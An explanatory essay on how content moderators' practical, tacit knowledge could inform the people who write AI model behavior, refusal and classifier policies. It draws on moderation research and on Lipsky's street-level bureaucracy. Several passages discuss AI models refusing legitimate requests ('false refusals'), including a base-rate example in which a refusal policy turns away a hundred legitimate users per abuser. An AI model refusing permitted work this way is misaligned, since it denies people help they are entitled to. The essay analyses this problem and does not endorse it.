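# How Content Moderators' Practical Knowledge Can Reach the People Who Write AI Model Behavior Policies

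## Who moderates, who writes model policies, and what tacit knowledge is

Content moderators check what people post online against a platform's rules and decide what may stay up. People also bring fraud, harassment and threats to chatbots, so companies that develop AI models have to decide which users to stop and how the model should answer them. A *model behavior policy* is any document that covers how the model should answer. People who review abuse case by case learn to recognize patterns that these policies don't cover, but other people usually write the policies.

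### Moderators, queues and escalation

*Commercial Content Moderation* (Roberts, 2016) describes the paid screening of what users upload. The workers live all over the world, earn low wages and have little standing in the companies they serve, and they almost always work in secret. On many large platforms, a moderator sees a published post only after a user flags it. The flagged post waits in a queue until a moderator decides what the rules require. The person who makes that decision is a *frontline moderator*, whoever employs them.

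Some of these decisions are hard. Moderators told Roberts that hate speech takes time to review, because they may have to watch a long video to judge the intent behind a small part of it. A moderator in another country also has to learn the racist and homophobic language of a culture that is not their own.

Moderators work for different kinds of employers. In a review of Roberts's later book, Gerrard lists in-house moderators on site at the technology company, "boutique" moderators at brand-management firms, call-center moderators at large outsourcing companies, and people who take single tasks on microlabor websites. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the same book gives a total of more than 100,000 moderators for the mainstream social media platforms as of around 2019.

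*Trust and safety* is the part of a technology company that writes and enforces rules against abuse, and its professional body is the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA). According to TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, platforms tend to give outside vendors high-volume work with settled procedures. They use in-house contractors, often for six or twelve months, to test new procedures while the policy is still changing. Employees handle escalations, which are cases passed upward because they are risky, urgent or unclear. There are tens or hundreds of these, compared with thousands of ordinary reports.

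The arrangement also determines how much each person can see, and the people who handle the most cases often have the least access to the details of each one. For example, an outside vendor's moderator may be able to act on a message that a user reported but lack the access to look through a suspected child sex offender's inbox.

Moderators can sometimes reach the policy writers directly. At a Silicon Valley firm that Roberts calls MegaTech, moderators could send a video from the queue to a policy group of four or five people, with a note saying that they did not understand why it was allowed, or that they thought it should come down although no policy covered it. The two groups met every week. One moderator repeatedly objected that the internal policy did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. The policy group always let him speak but never changed the rule. This is one worker's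 account of one company, so it does not show how common such meetings are.

### The equivalent workers at an AI company

An AI developer has reviewers who read flagged conversations, and their work is the most like that of a moderator working through a queue. It also has abuse investigators, who follow a suspicious account or group over time. Many developers also pay contracted raters to score or rank a model's answers, and use the results in training and testing. These raters usually know little about the person who asked the question.

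Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team with experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the rules for users, advises the staff who train the model, and enforces the rules after release through automated detection and human review. To find the most severe misuse, threat intelligence investigators compare an account's activity with normal patterns, look for abuse that existing detection has missed, and monitor hacker forums and messaging platforms. Some misuse is visible only across many interactions, so Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and examines the account as a whole.

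Anthropic thus has policy and enforcement staff on one team, which should help them work more closely together. The company does not say how many human reviewers it has, whether they are employees or contractors, or how something a reviewer notices gets into a policy.

Reviewing a conversation also differs from reviewing a post because the reviewer has to judge both the user and the model. The user may have broken the rules while the model answered correctly, or the model may have refused a legitimate request, which is known as a *false refusal*. A reviewer who looks only for misbehaving users will miss false refusals.

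### Five documents that are easy to confuse

| Document | What it covers | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | What users may do with the model | The developer's enforcement staff and systems |
| Model specification | How the model should behave in general | Staff who train and test the model, and the model itself |
| Refusal policy | Which requests the model should decline, answer in part or redirect | Staff who train and test the model, and the model itself |
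| Enforcement guidelines | How to decide single cases under a general policy | Human reviewers |
| Classifier policy | Which label fits a message or conversation | An automated classifier |

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a text message that appears to come from a bank. The usage policy bans fraud. The model specification contains general principles about avoiding harm and not assuming the worst of people. Under the refusal policy, the model might decline to write a ready-to-send message but explain how such messages deceive people. The enforcement guidelines cover what a reviewer should do with the account, for example whether to issue a warning after one request and a ban after twenty. The classifier policy defines fraud for the automated system that flags the conversation. If the user trains bank staff to spot scams, the request is a *benign look-alike*, a legitimate request with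 the surface features of abuse, and each of the five documents could handle it well or badly.

Platforms have long kept both a public and an internal version of their rules. TSPA's *Policy Development* distinguishes community standards, which are public, readable and fairly imprecise, from enforcement guidelines, which give detailed instructions and often include decision trees. Companies have mostly kept the guidelines private, partly because abusers could use the details to evade them and partly because the guidelines change so often.

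TSPA uses a nudity ban to show how guidelines grow. A platform bans images of bare female nipples and finds it is removing photographs of breastfeeding. It adds an exception for breastfeeding, which then lets through fetish images of adults. It limits the exception to breastfeeding a human child, and reviewers then need a way to judge who counts as a child. Each addition settles some cases but makes the guidelines longer and harder to learn. It also reduces the reviewer's *discretion*, the room to choose an outcome when a case is new or strange.

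OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-known model specification. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, that separate usage policies cover what people may do, and that the Spec leaves out many internal policy distinctions. It is written mainly for human readers. It contains a small set of hard rules that apply to everyone and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change.

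The Model Spec contains some of OpenAI's refusal rules. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, that it intended the section "Stay in bounds" to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. A list of reasons does not settle whether to refuse a particular message, and the finer distinctions may well be in internal documents that outsiders cannot read.

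Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's text as rules of action and Anthropic's as a description of character. A moderator's observation would have to be written as a rule or example in OpenAI's text and as part of an explanation in Anthropic's.

### How a document affects a model

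Writing a sentence into a policy does not by itself change what a model does. There are four main routes.

- **Training.** Developers turn the policy into material from which the model learns. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to generate example interactions and rankings of responses.
- **Evaluation.** Staff write test scenarios from the policy and check the model's answers against it. OpenAI has published a set that aims to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples.
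- **System prompts.** These are instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's conversation. Anthropic can also add instructions during a conversation, for instance when it detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.
- **Classifiers.** A separate model labels conversations, and the developer blocks, steers or reviews them accordingly. If the classifier is a language model working from the written policy itself, the method is called *policy-as-prompt*.

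The routes differ in speed. An edit to a system prompt or a classifier's prompt takes effect as soon as somebody deploys it, while an edit to a specification may have to wait for further training, and even then the model may not follow it. OpenAI says its models depart from the Spec because training lags behind the text, training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, no training covers every situation, and a model can give right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said again in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. So when a model mishandles a kind of abuse that moderators know well, the fault may lie in the text or in the training, and rewriting the text won't fix a fault in the training.

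### Who writes the Model Spec

In March 2026, OpenAI said that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. It said that dozens of people had contributed text and that many more had given their views, including people from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications, global affairs and other functions.

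That list does not name moderators or conversation reviewers, though "safety", "policy" and the unnamed functions could each include them. It is also unclear whether "anyone at OpenAI" includes people who work for an outside vendor.

The company gives four usual causes of a change to the Spec:

- feedback from the public, including confusing passages and failures in the models' behavior;
- problems that staff notice in development and testing, such as wording that two reasonable people read differently;
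- changes to OpenAI's underlying behavior and safety policies;
- new capabilities and products.

A reviewer's observation could enter through any of the first three. The third may matter most, because OpenAI describes much of the writing as "translation", which means making existing work on behavior, safety and policy simpler and better organized. On that description, much of the substance is settled before anyone drafts the Spec, and a moderator who wants to influence it would do better to reach the people who wrote the earlier policies. Simplifying can also easily remove the unusual details that distinguish abuse from content that resembles it.

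OpenAI has since reorganized the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, groups the company's guidance under five values and says that models need good judgment where their instructions run out. Mowshowitz compared the versions and found the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Moderators see many difficult cases.

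### Tacit knowledge

Some of what moderators know is hard to write down for reasons unrelated to company structure. *Tacit knowledge* is what a person can do or recognize but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot fully. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His best-known version of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", appeared later in *The Tacit Dimension*.

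His explanation depends on two kinds of awareness. A person attends to a whole, such as a face or a bicycle ride, while relying on the particulars that make it up, such as the shape of a mouth or small muscle movements. The rider knows these particulars only through what they contribute to the whole, and focusing fully on them spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

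Polanyi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to expert recognition as well as physical skill. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. A moderator plausibly does something similar when they sense that a friendly conversation with a child is leading toward harm.

Polanyi cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. A person can therefore make a correct decision but explain it incorrectly, which is a risk for anyone who plans to interview moderators. Polanyi thought such cues could still be identified, and the subjects could easily observe the shock syllables once somebody had pointed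 them out. He also thought that taking a skill apart deepens understanding of it, provided that the learner puts it together again afterward.

The sociologist Harry Collins found the idea of tacit knowledge too imprecise, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he divides it into three kinds according to what keeps people from writing it down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, because someone is keeping it secret or doesn't realize that another person needs it. For example, a moderator may know that drug sellers have adopted a certain emoji but never have mentioned it because nobody asked. This kind of knowledge is easy to document, at least a piece at a time.

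*Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes that science can explain it in principle, but the explanation is of little use to a beginner, who still has to practice. This kind of knowledge probably matters least in moderation, which is desk work.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Deciding whether a slur between friends is an insult or a joke takes the same kind of judgment. A policy writer can record the answers to past cases, but the next case may depend on usage that has since changed. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that a future scientific account of social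 life might change that. An AI model may have absorbed some of it from the human writing in its training data, without any policy, though how much would need to be tested.

In practice the three kinds usually occur together, and they feel alike to the person trying to learn them. Collins first studied scientists learning to build a new type of laser. They needed contact with people who had already built one, which made the knowledge look mysterious, but he later concluded that much of it was relational. Similarly, a moderator who says "I just know it when I see it" may have some knowledge that could be written down within hours, and the only way to find out which part is to go through actual cases with them.

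## Identifying what moderators know that written rules leave out

Many moderators sign agreements not to talk about their work, so outsiders know how they make decisions mainly from a few researchers who interviewed or watched them. The studies are small, but they record what moderators noticed in particular posts. These details can be used to sort moderators' knowledge into kinds and ask how each could get into a policy.

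### The main studies

The Social Science Research Council describes Roberts's *Behind the Screen* (2019) as the first extensive ethnographic study of the content moderation industry, with interviews from Silicon Valley to the Philippines. For her earlier dissertation, also called *Behind the Screen*, Roberts (2014) interviewed seven people at three companies. Three were moderators at MegaTech. The other four, two of them managers, worked for either a firm that manages brands' social media pages or a digital news company. Roberts found most of the seven through personal contacts and referrals, so they may not be typical.

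Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators in India. They describe moderation as *sensemaking*, or settling on a workable explanation of an unclear situation. Four mental processes affect each decision: moderators identify patterns, react with their own perceptions, use knowledge they share with colleagues, and look for an efficient way through the task. Skilled moderators retain what they learn for later cases. Only part of this knowledge is about abuse. The researchers concluded that moderators aim for a plausible decision more than a consistent one.

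For *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) analyzed qualitative data from leading platforms in China. They say that moderators have "bounded discretion," meaning that they make real choices within limits set by the platform and the other forces acting on it. The moderators' inconsistencies become part of how the platform governs. For *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance* (2026), the same researchers observed the work at three very large platforms and interviewed staff. Moderators there had to satisfy both the government's demand for political security and the company's interest in traffic.

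The most detailed evidence about language comes from the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, when calls for ethnic violence spread on Facebook and Twitter. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute and several universities later asked seven people who knew the conflict well, including journalists, activists and a former moderator, to label posts about it. The seven labeled 340 posts from a collection of 5.5 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, reports that they worked for four months from a codebook based on X's policies and met to discuss their disagreements. The researchers also interviewed 15 moderators who had worked for an outsourcing company.

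Together, these studies describe six kinds of knowledge.

### Patterns across cases

A MegaTech moderator whom Roberts calls Max Breen described "dare videos", in which young teenagers, mostly girls, said on camera that they were bored and asked viewers for dares. Adults replied with requests such as "show us your feet", which the children did not recognize as sexual. A moderator who saw one of these videos could take it for a game, but one who had seen dozens would know what the adults wanted.

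Once a moderator has described the pattern, a policy writer can turn it into a rule, for example that a child's public request for dares is a safety risk and that reviewers should read the replies. That rule may miss the next version, in which adults offer a "challenge" or credit in an online game, so the policy also needs several examples that look different but have the same purpose. An AI model needs these examples even more than a moderator does, because it may see only a single request for "fun dares for a livestream".

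### Coded language and dialect

A policy writer can record some coded language in one line of a glossary. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, gives the example of the "OK" hand emoji, which expresses approval in the United States but is offensive in Brazil.

Nuredin Ali, one of the Tigray researchers, explains a harder word, "Woyane", in Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*. In Tigrinya, the language of Tigray, it means "revolutionary", but other people in Ethiopia and Eritrea may use it for a political party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front, or for Tigrayans as a whole. Platforms often protect ethnic groups more strongly than political parties, so a moderator has to work out who is speaking and whom they mean. A glossary can list the three meanings, but a reader needs example posts to learn to tell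 them apart.

Companies don't always put people with this knowledge on the right queue. The moderators in the Tigray study said the outsourcing company valued language skills in hiring but often assigned them content in languages or dialects they did not know because it was short of staff. It also tested their cultural awareness with questions about public figures and events, which anyone could look up. Roberts found a similar problem at the firm that managed brands' pages. It first hired college students to moderate comments on news sites, then replaced them with older people because the students did not know enough recent history to understand the arguments.

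Knowing what a community's terms mean is largely what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, because the meanings change as the community uses them. A written glossary goes out of date unless the company keeps people who still take part in that community.

### The history of an account

Breen told Roberts about a user who searched for dare videos and flagged them, which led MegaTech to remove thousands. Breen wondered whether the man enjoyed the videos and flagged them to have an excuse if anyone asked why he watched them. His searches and flags would look the same whether or not that was true. Breen acted on the flags anyway, which was sensible because each video could be judged on its own.

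Rules can cover whatever staff can count, such as how many of an account's flags were correct. MegaTech, for example, banned users after three strikes. Motive is harder to put into a rule, and a single post isn't enough to teach how to judge it. A useful example would have to include the account's whole history and an explanation of how an experienced reviewer interpreted it.

Moderators can only develop this skill if they see the history. Chatterjee and colleagues report in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), their own summary of the Indian study, that the software often separated a post from the conversation around it before the moderator saw it.

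### Abuse and its benign look-alikes

The same word can be an attack in one sentence and harmless in another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reprints pairs from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. In one pair, HateCheck labels "That's only natural for a queer like you" hateful and "We fought hard for queer rights" not hateful, but a list of banned words would treat both sentences alike.

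Breen made a similar distinction about violence. MegaTech allowed documentary footage of the Columbine school shooting but removed videos that glorified the killers, even though both could contain the same images. Failing to make such distinctions can silence whole communities. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, reports that technology companies have removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech.

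A rule can state what matters, such as whether a video documents violence or celebrates it, but people learn where the line is from examples. Pairs of similar cases with different answers are especially useful because the reader can see which detail changes the answer. Moderators are well placed to supply the harmless example in each pair because they review false alarms every day.

### New tactics

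Melinda Green, who moderated comments for the digital news company in Roberts's study, worked with an automatic profanity filter. Users got around it by putting asterisks in slurs or choosing less common ones, some of which Green had to look up. She said the lists of banned words were "never long enough". The experts in the Tigray study had the same trouble with their codebook, which lacked new words people were using to dehumanize ethnic groups.

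A newly discovered slur is perhaps the easiest piece of moderators' knowledge to write down, since somebody can add it to a list within minutes. It is also among the quickest to become outdated, because users move on to another word. Green could spot an insult before she knew what it meant, presumably because the rest of the comment made her suspicious. A list can't capture that ability, so a company keeps it only by having experienced people read recent cases.

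### Rules that fail in use

Josh Santos, another MegaTech moderator, noticed that the company kept graphic footage of the war in Syria but removed very similar footage of the drug war in Mexico. When he objected, the policy group told him the Mexican violence was not newsworthy enough. His colleague Caitlyn Brooks had noticed the same difference and did not know why it existed.

Two moderators had thus seen that the rule treated similar cases differently. Santos also believed this was because one member of the policy group cared especially about the Middle East. He was guessing, and the policy group might have given a different reason. Moderators can see a rule's effects directly but often have to infer its purpose.

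Santos also found that the procedure for reporting suicidal messages to the authorities was so cumbersome that many moderators avoided it. He introduced a faster procedure, and more moderators began reporting the messages.

This kind of knowledge is the easiest to turn into a rule or a correction, because the moderator can already describe the problem and only needs someone to act on it. Zhao and Zhang found that moderators' corrections at the three Chinese platforms led to changes in both the algorithms and the written guidelines.

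### What a company loses when moderators leave

MegaTech hired its moderators for one year. After a three-month break they could return for one more year, and then they had to leave the team for good. Santos thought he was at his best after four or five months. He then slowed down, partly because new borderline cases kept making him question what he had learned. A manager who counted videos would have seen his performance decline, though he may have been slower partly because he better understood how hard the cases were. Santos also said that people with no prospect of a permanent job get a little lazy.

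Keeping moderators in the job longer can seriously harm them. Breen said that nobody should do the job for more than a year and that its effects on him were permanent. Santos said MegaTech cited psychological harm as the reason for its one-year contracts, though he would probably have taken the job permanently if he could. Gan (2023) interviewed TikTok moderators for *Interpretation Makes All the Difference* and found that burnout or disillusionment eventually ended their attachment to the company.

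High turnover isn't universal, however. *The manufacturing of (Un)stability* (2026), based on fieldwork and 21 interviews, describes moderation as a relatively stable occupation for many workers in China. A company that wants to benefit from moderators' experience could also move them to less distressing work, such as training or policy, before reviewing content harms them.

### Why moderators do not always know best

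Moderators see more cases than anyone else, but people who decide thousands of cases also form habits, which they can mistake for expertise. Policy writers therefore should not simply adopt moderators' judgments.

Speed causes many of these habits. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that the moderators in Chatterjee's study received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. Employers still expected at least 95% accuracy. The Tigray experts' batches of 55 posts were meant to take up to an hour, or a little over a minute per post.

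Chatterjee and colleagues used screen sharing to watch how moderators kept up. Reducing a post's visibility took four steps, while deleting it took two. One moderator skipped the posts that needed reduced visibility, so impersonations often stayed up until someone else dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators deleted posts outright because it was quicker. Another moderator had instructions to remove every word the software highlighted on a profile, and she did so without considering the context.

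Over time, these moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short personal list of "dos and don'ts". Some of its entries may capture real tacit knowledge about abuse, but others may exist only because they save time. One way for an interviewer to tell them apart is to give the moderator the same cases again with no time limit and see which decisions change.

Personal bias is harder to detect. Green regularly removed Bible verses that users posted to tell gay people they were going to hell, and she admitted that another moderator might have allowed them. She may well have been right about those comments, but a rule against quoting scripture based on her practice would also remove much ordinary religious speech. HIIG cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that found that, online, humans as well as machines silence people who describe their encounters with racism.

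The evidence for bias from a moderator's national culture is weaker. Breen said that before he joined the company, a team of contractors in India had removed pictures of families in swimwear. A researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute spent a year interviewing Indian moderators, executives at Indian moderation firms and policy specialists at global platforms, and found such allegations "largely unsupported". Training taught the moderators what Western clients expected. The executives had an obvious interest in rejecting the allegations, but Breen's story is not strong evidence for them because it is secondhand.

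Moderators can also learn what pleases an employer and come to regard it as good judgment. At the Chinese platforms, part of a moderator's skill was avoiding punishment from the government without losing too much traffic. A moderator could be good at this without knowing whether a post harms anyone.

The queue gives moderators a distorted picture of the public. Green said that the job made her much less likely to assume the best of people, and she came to believe that 90% of those who post in online forums don't intend to have a conversation. Yet Santos estimated that half of the videos his team reviewed broke no rule, even though users had flagged them as suspicious.

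Suppose that 1,000 abusive users and 100,000 legitimate ones ask a chatbot the same question, and that a detector flags 500 people from each group. Half of the people in the reviewer's queue are abusive, so the reviewer reasonably learns to distrust the question. But only about one in a hundred of all the people who ask it is abusive, so a policy of refusing to answer would turn away 100 legitimate users for every abusive one. The reviewer's knowledge of how abusers phrase the question could still be accurate and useful, but a policy writer can't use it to estimate how common abusers are.

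### Separating knowledge from habit

A policy writer can start by giving the same cases to several reviewers who have not discussed them. If they reach the same decision for the same reasons, the judgment is less likely to be one person's quirk. Even experts can differ widely. In the Tigray study, the seven experts disagreed on 71% of the posts at first and on 40% after five rounds of discussion.

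How a group settles disagreements also affects the result. According to Iyer, 51% of the labels from a majority vote would have differed from those the experts reached through discussion. The outsourcing company used majority votes, and its moderators said that the larger ethnic group always won, right or wrong. But in discussion, one expert sometimes persuaded all the others, so reviewers should record their decisions before they talk.

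Moderators can also agree because they all make the same mistake, such as deleting the highlighted words. Choosing reviewers who know different things helps reduce this risk. In the Tigray study, journalists were better at spotting misinformation, and activists were better at spotting slurs against particular communities. A reviewer who disagrees with everyone else may be right if they are the only one who knows the dialect.

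A company can check moderators' judgments without relying on anyone's opinion by looking at later events, such as whether a suspicious account was later used for fraud or whether a user won an appeal. Moderators seldom learn these results. Santos said that at MegaTech, the authorities credited his team with preventing nine suicides out of about 800 suicidal videos, and that the team heard back only when things had gone well. He wondered what had happened to the others. Moderators who hear only about successes can't find out which of their judgments were wrong.

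Companies need early signs that a moderation judgment is wrong, and the people targeted by posts can often provide them. The most serious outcomes come too late to be used to test a judgment. In 2021, militiamen murdered Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, after Facebook posts had described him as a traitor and called for his killing. Users had reported posts about him several times, but Facebook had not removed them.

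Those people may also recognize harm, or harmless speech, that every reviewer has misread. For *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed 562 frequent social media users and spoke with users, language activists, moderators and company representatives about four languages. It found that local researchers had worked with their communities to collect posts in particular dialects, but often felt that technology companies did not listen to them.

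Members of a community also disagree. Even the Tigray experts could not always agree on whether a post was dehumanizing. A company should ask several people from the affected group and record where they differ. If the reviewers agree but most of the people affected think they are wrong, the reviewers are probably all missing something, and the policy writer should reexamine the cases before turning the reviewers' judgment into a rule.

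## Finding where the knowledge is lost on its way to policy writers

A moderator's judgment can be correct and still never reach a policy writer. Understanding why the staff who apply rules know things that the people who write them don't helps to find where that judgment is lost. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, gives the standard explanation.

### How routines become policy

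Street-level bureaucrats are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. Teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges are examples.

Lipsky's argument begins with the conflicting goals that public agencies often have. The police are supposed to both keep order and enforce the law, and a welfare office is supposed to both support poor families and make them less dependent on welfare. When legislators can't agree on which goal matters more, they often leave the agency to work it out, and much of the choice falls to the worker handling the case.

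That worker has too many cases and too little time. In one court Lipsky mentions, 72% of cases took a minute or less. Adding staff may not help for long, because demand for a free service tends to grow with the supply.

Writing more rules doesn't solve the problem either. Welfare departments had so many regulations, which changed so often, that staff could consistently follow only the most basic ones.

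Workers cope by developing routines. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it, so the officer arrests both people. For those two people, that routine is the policy, although no legislator voted for it. Lipsky concluded that workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

If he is right, managers can learn about a rule by studying how workers get around it. The US Veterans Administration once barred its hospitals from treating outpatients, except those who needed care before a planned admission. Doctors put many patients on the pre-admission list, but the hospitals admitted very few of them. When the agency later allowed outpatient care, one hospital's new program took in 148 patients in five months, while its pre-admission list shrank from 122 to 73. Lipsky infers that doctors had been using the exception to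 treat people who needed care but did not need to be admitted.

Workers can also use exceptions to defeat a good rule. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to racially integrate its housing projects by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Some staff wanted to keep favoring elderly, poor white applicants, so they told those applicants how to qualify as emergencies.

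When workers use an exception to a rule heavily, a manager can tell where to ask questions, but not whether the workers or the people who wrote the rule are right. On a social media platform, the equivalent would be a label that moderators apply far more often than its definition would suggest.

### How well the theory fits moderators

Moderators work under many of the same pressures and develop similar routines. The Indian moderator who skipped impersonation posts to save time had in effect made the impersonation policy more lenient.

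The theory fits less well in other respects. A teacher can respond to a child in many ways, while a moderator usually follows detailed instructions and chooses from a short list of actions. Zhao and Zhang call this bounded discretion. Much of the remaining choice is in interpretation, such as deciding whether a joke counts as mockery. Lipsky treats discretion as a matter of degree and expects his analysis to explain less where workers have less of it.

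Teachers and police officers meet the people they judge, so they can ask questions and hear explanations or objections before deciding. A moderator sees only what the review software displays, and hears from the user, if at all, after the decision. Moderators can therefore learn a lot about posts while knowing little about the people who wrote them.

The biggest difference between moderators and the workers Lipsky describes may be power. Many of Lipsky's workers have a union or civil service protection, and their managers depend on them to get anything done, so the managers have to bargain. A moderator on a short contract with an outsourcing company has much less bargaining power. A principal is likely to find out when teachers resist a policy, but contracted moderators who dislike a policy may follow it or quit, and whoever wrote it may never learn that anything was wrong.

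*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky pays too little attention to managers, who also have significant discretion. This matters especially in outsourced moderation, where a contractor's managers may interpret the platform's rules before moderators apply them.

### Starting from the point of delivery

Elmore's *Backward mapping* (1979) describes how to design policy from the front line up. The usual method, forward mapping, starts with what policymakers intend and works down through the organization, spelling out what each level must do. Backward mapping starts at the bottom, with the specific behavior that makes a policy necessary. The designer decides what should change there, then moves up one level at a time, asking what each unit can do to bring about the change and what it needs in order to do it. The designer writes the policy after working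 through all the levels.

In the case of the bank trainer who asks a chatbot for a sample scam message, a developer using forward mapping would start with the aim of preventing fraud, write a refusal policy, and derive training examples and reviewer instructions from it. With backward mapping, the developer would start with two real conversations, one in which the model refused to help the trainer and one in which it wrote a message for a fraudster. The developer would then ask what detail separates them, whether a reviewer can see that detail, and whether the review form has a place to report a false refusal. The developer might find that the form needs changing more than the policy does.

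Starting at the front line doesn't mean letting frontline workers set the policy's aims. A company also has legal duties and must weigh the interests of people who never appear in a moderator's queue.

People at the top may also find it hard to keep working this way. In *Where's the "Up" in Bottom-Up Reform?*, Honig (2004) studied city policymakers in Oakland, California, who took part in a "bottom-up" education reform in the 1990s. Over time, they tended to go back to methods consistent with traditional top-down policymaking.

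### When system designers have the discretion

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) describes what happens when computers take over routine decisions, such as those about student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Caseworkers at first judged individual cases, then entered information into software that guided their choices. Eventually the software decided nearly all cases. The discretion moved to the people who designed the system, because laws contain vague terms and whoever turns a law into software has to choose one meaning of each term for everyone.

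The developer of an AI model is in a similar position. The people who write the refusal policy, choose the training examples and write the classifier's prompt decide in advance how the model should answer many messages, and no employee decides on each message as it arrives. A caseworker could quietly make an exception to a bad rule, but a reviewer who reads a flagged conversation the next day can't change the answer the user received. The reviewer's knowledge can improve future answers only if it reaches the designers.

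In *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that a street-level bureaucrat who meets a strange case can think about what the rule is for and refine their understanding of it before deciding. An algorithm, they say, applies a boundary that its training has already fixed, sometimes with great confidence, and can adjust that boundary only after the decision, often only after someone has pointed out a mistake.

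They illustrate this with Facebook's exception for breastfeeding photos, which it made after mothers protested in 2008 and which resembles the one in TSPA's example. When unexpected photos arrived, such as one in which the baby wasn't eating, the moderation team debated what each choice would imply before deciding what to allow. Facebook later used an automated nudity detector, which removed several of these kinds of photo because its training had already determined how it would classify them.

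Part of the contrast between the team and the machine is that only the team had time to argue. An individual moderator with just seconds for each post can't reflect much either.

The claim no longer holds in its original form for the language models of 2026, which can reason in writing before they answer. They can compare an unfamiliar request with the purpose of a written policy, and they can ask the user a question or refer the case to a person if the developer has provided for that. The argument still applies to the simpler classifiers that companies use to screen large volumes of content cheaply.

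One part of the argument still applies to language models. A police officer who has settled a strange case remembers it when a similar one comes along, but a language model doesn't normally carry what it worked out in one user's conversation into another's. Someone has to record the case and add it to the policy, the prompt, the training data or some other store the model can consult.

The model also has to detect that a case is unusual. If it treats a new slur as an ordinary word, it may miss the insult even if it reasons carefully. A moderator who belongs to the affected community might recognize the slur at once. Because the same model answers everyone, it can repeat the mistake in many conversations before anyone corrects it.

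### Facebook's rules in 2018 and 2019

BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, published in September 2019, shows how moderators' questions reached Facebook's policy writers and how responses came back. It draws on hundreds of pages of leaked rule documents and on interviews with current and former moderators at Cognizant and Accenture, two Facebook contractors.

Cognizant's moderators could not contact Facebook directly. A moderator with a question told a team leader, who entered it in a spreadsheet of queries for Facebook. Cognizant also had a policy team of about six or seven people who interpreted Facebook's rules. Moderators at its Phoenix site said one middle manager did most of this work, so the whole operation depended on his understanding.

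Moderators said the questions in the spreadsheet often went unanswered. Sometimes an answer reached only the person who had asked, and others then asked the same question. Most moderators could not tell whether a clarification came from Facebook or from someone at Cognizant.

The rules also kept changing. Updates typically arrived as presentations of 10 to 20 slides, and BuzzFeed News reviewed 18 of them. One from December 2018 covered the vomiting emoji, dead suicide bombers, images of cannibalism and dangerous viral challenges.

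The rapper XXXTentacion was shot dead in June 2018 while awaiting trial on charges that included domestic battery. Some users mocked his death, and others condemned him as an abuser. Facebook's rules normally required moderators to mark mockery of a death as cruel, which blurred the post and sent its author a warning. Cognizant's team leaders told moderators to mark mocking posts as cruel even when they called him an abuser. One former moderator said they also deleted valid posts that only condemned domestic abusers.

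Cognizant's leaders eventually raised the matter with Facebook, which told them to do the opposite. Facebook said XXXTentacion was a "violent criminal", so the rule against mockery did not protect him. But the written exemption covered people who had been convicted, and he had not been convicted. According to another former moderator, users could then make cruel jokes about murder in general as long as he was the punchline.

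Two months later, users posted jokes about the death of Senator John McCain, who was 81 and had a brain tumor. Facebook had a separate rule against mocking a "premature" death but hadn't defined the term. Moderators debated whether McCain's death was premature, given that he had outlived the average American. Cognizant's managers asked Facebook for a definition only after McCain's televised funeral. A few months later, Facebook defined a premature death as one with an external cause, such as an accident, murder or suicide. Under that definition, users could mock McCain for dying, though another rule still prohibited mocking his cancer.

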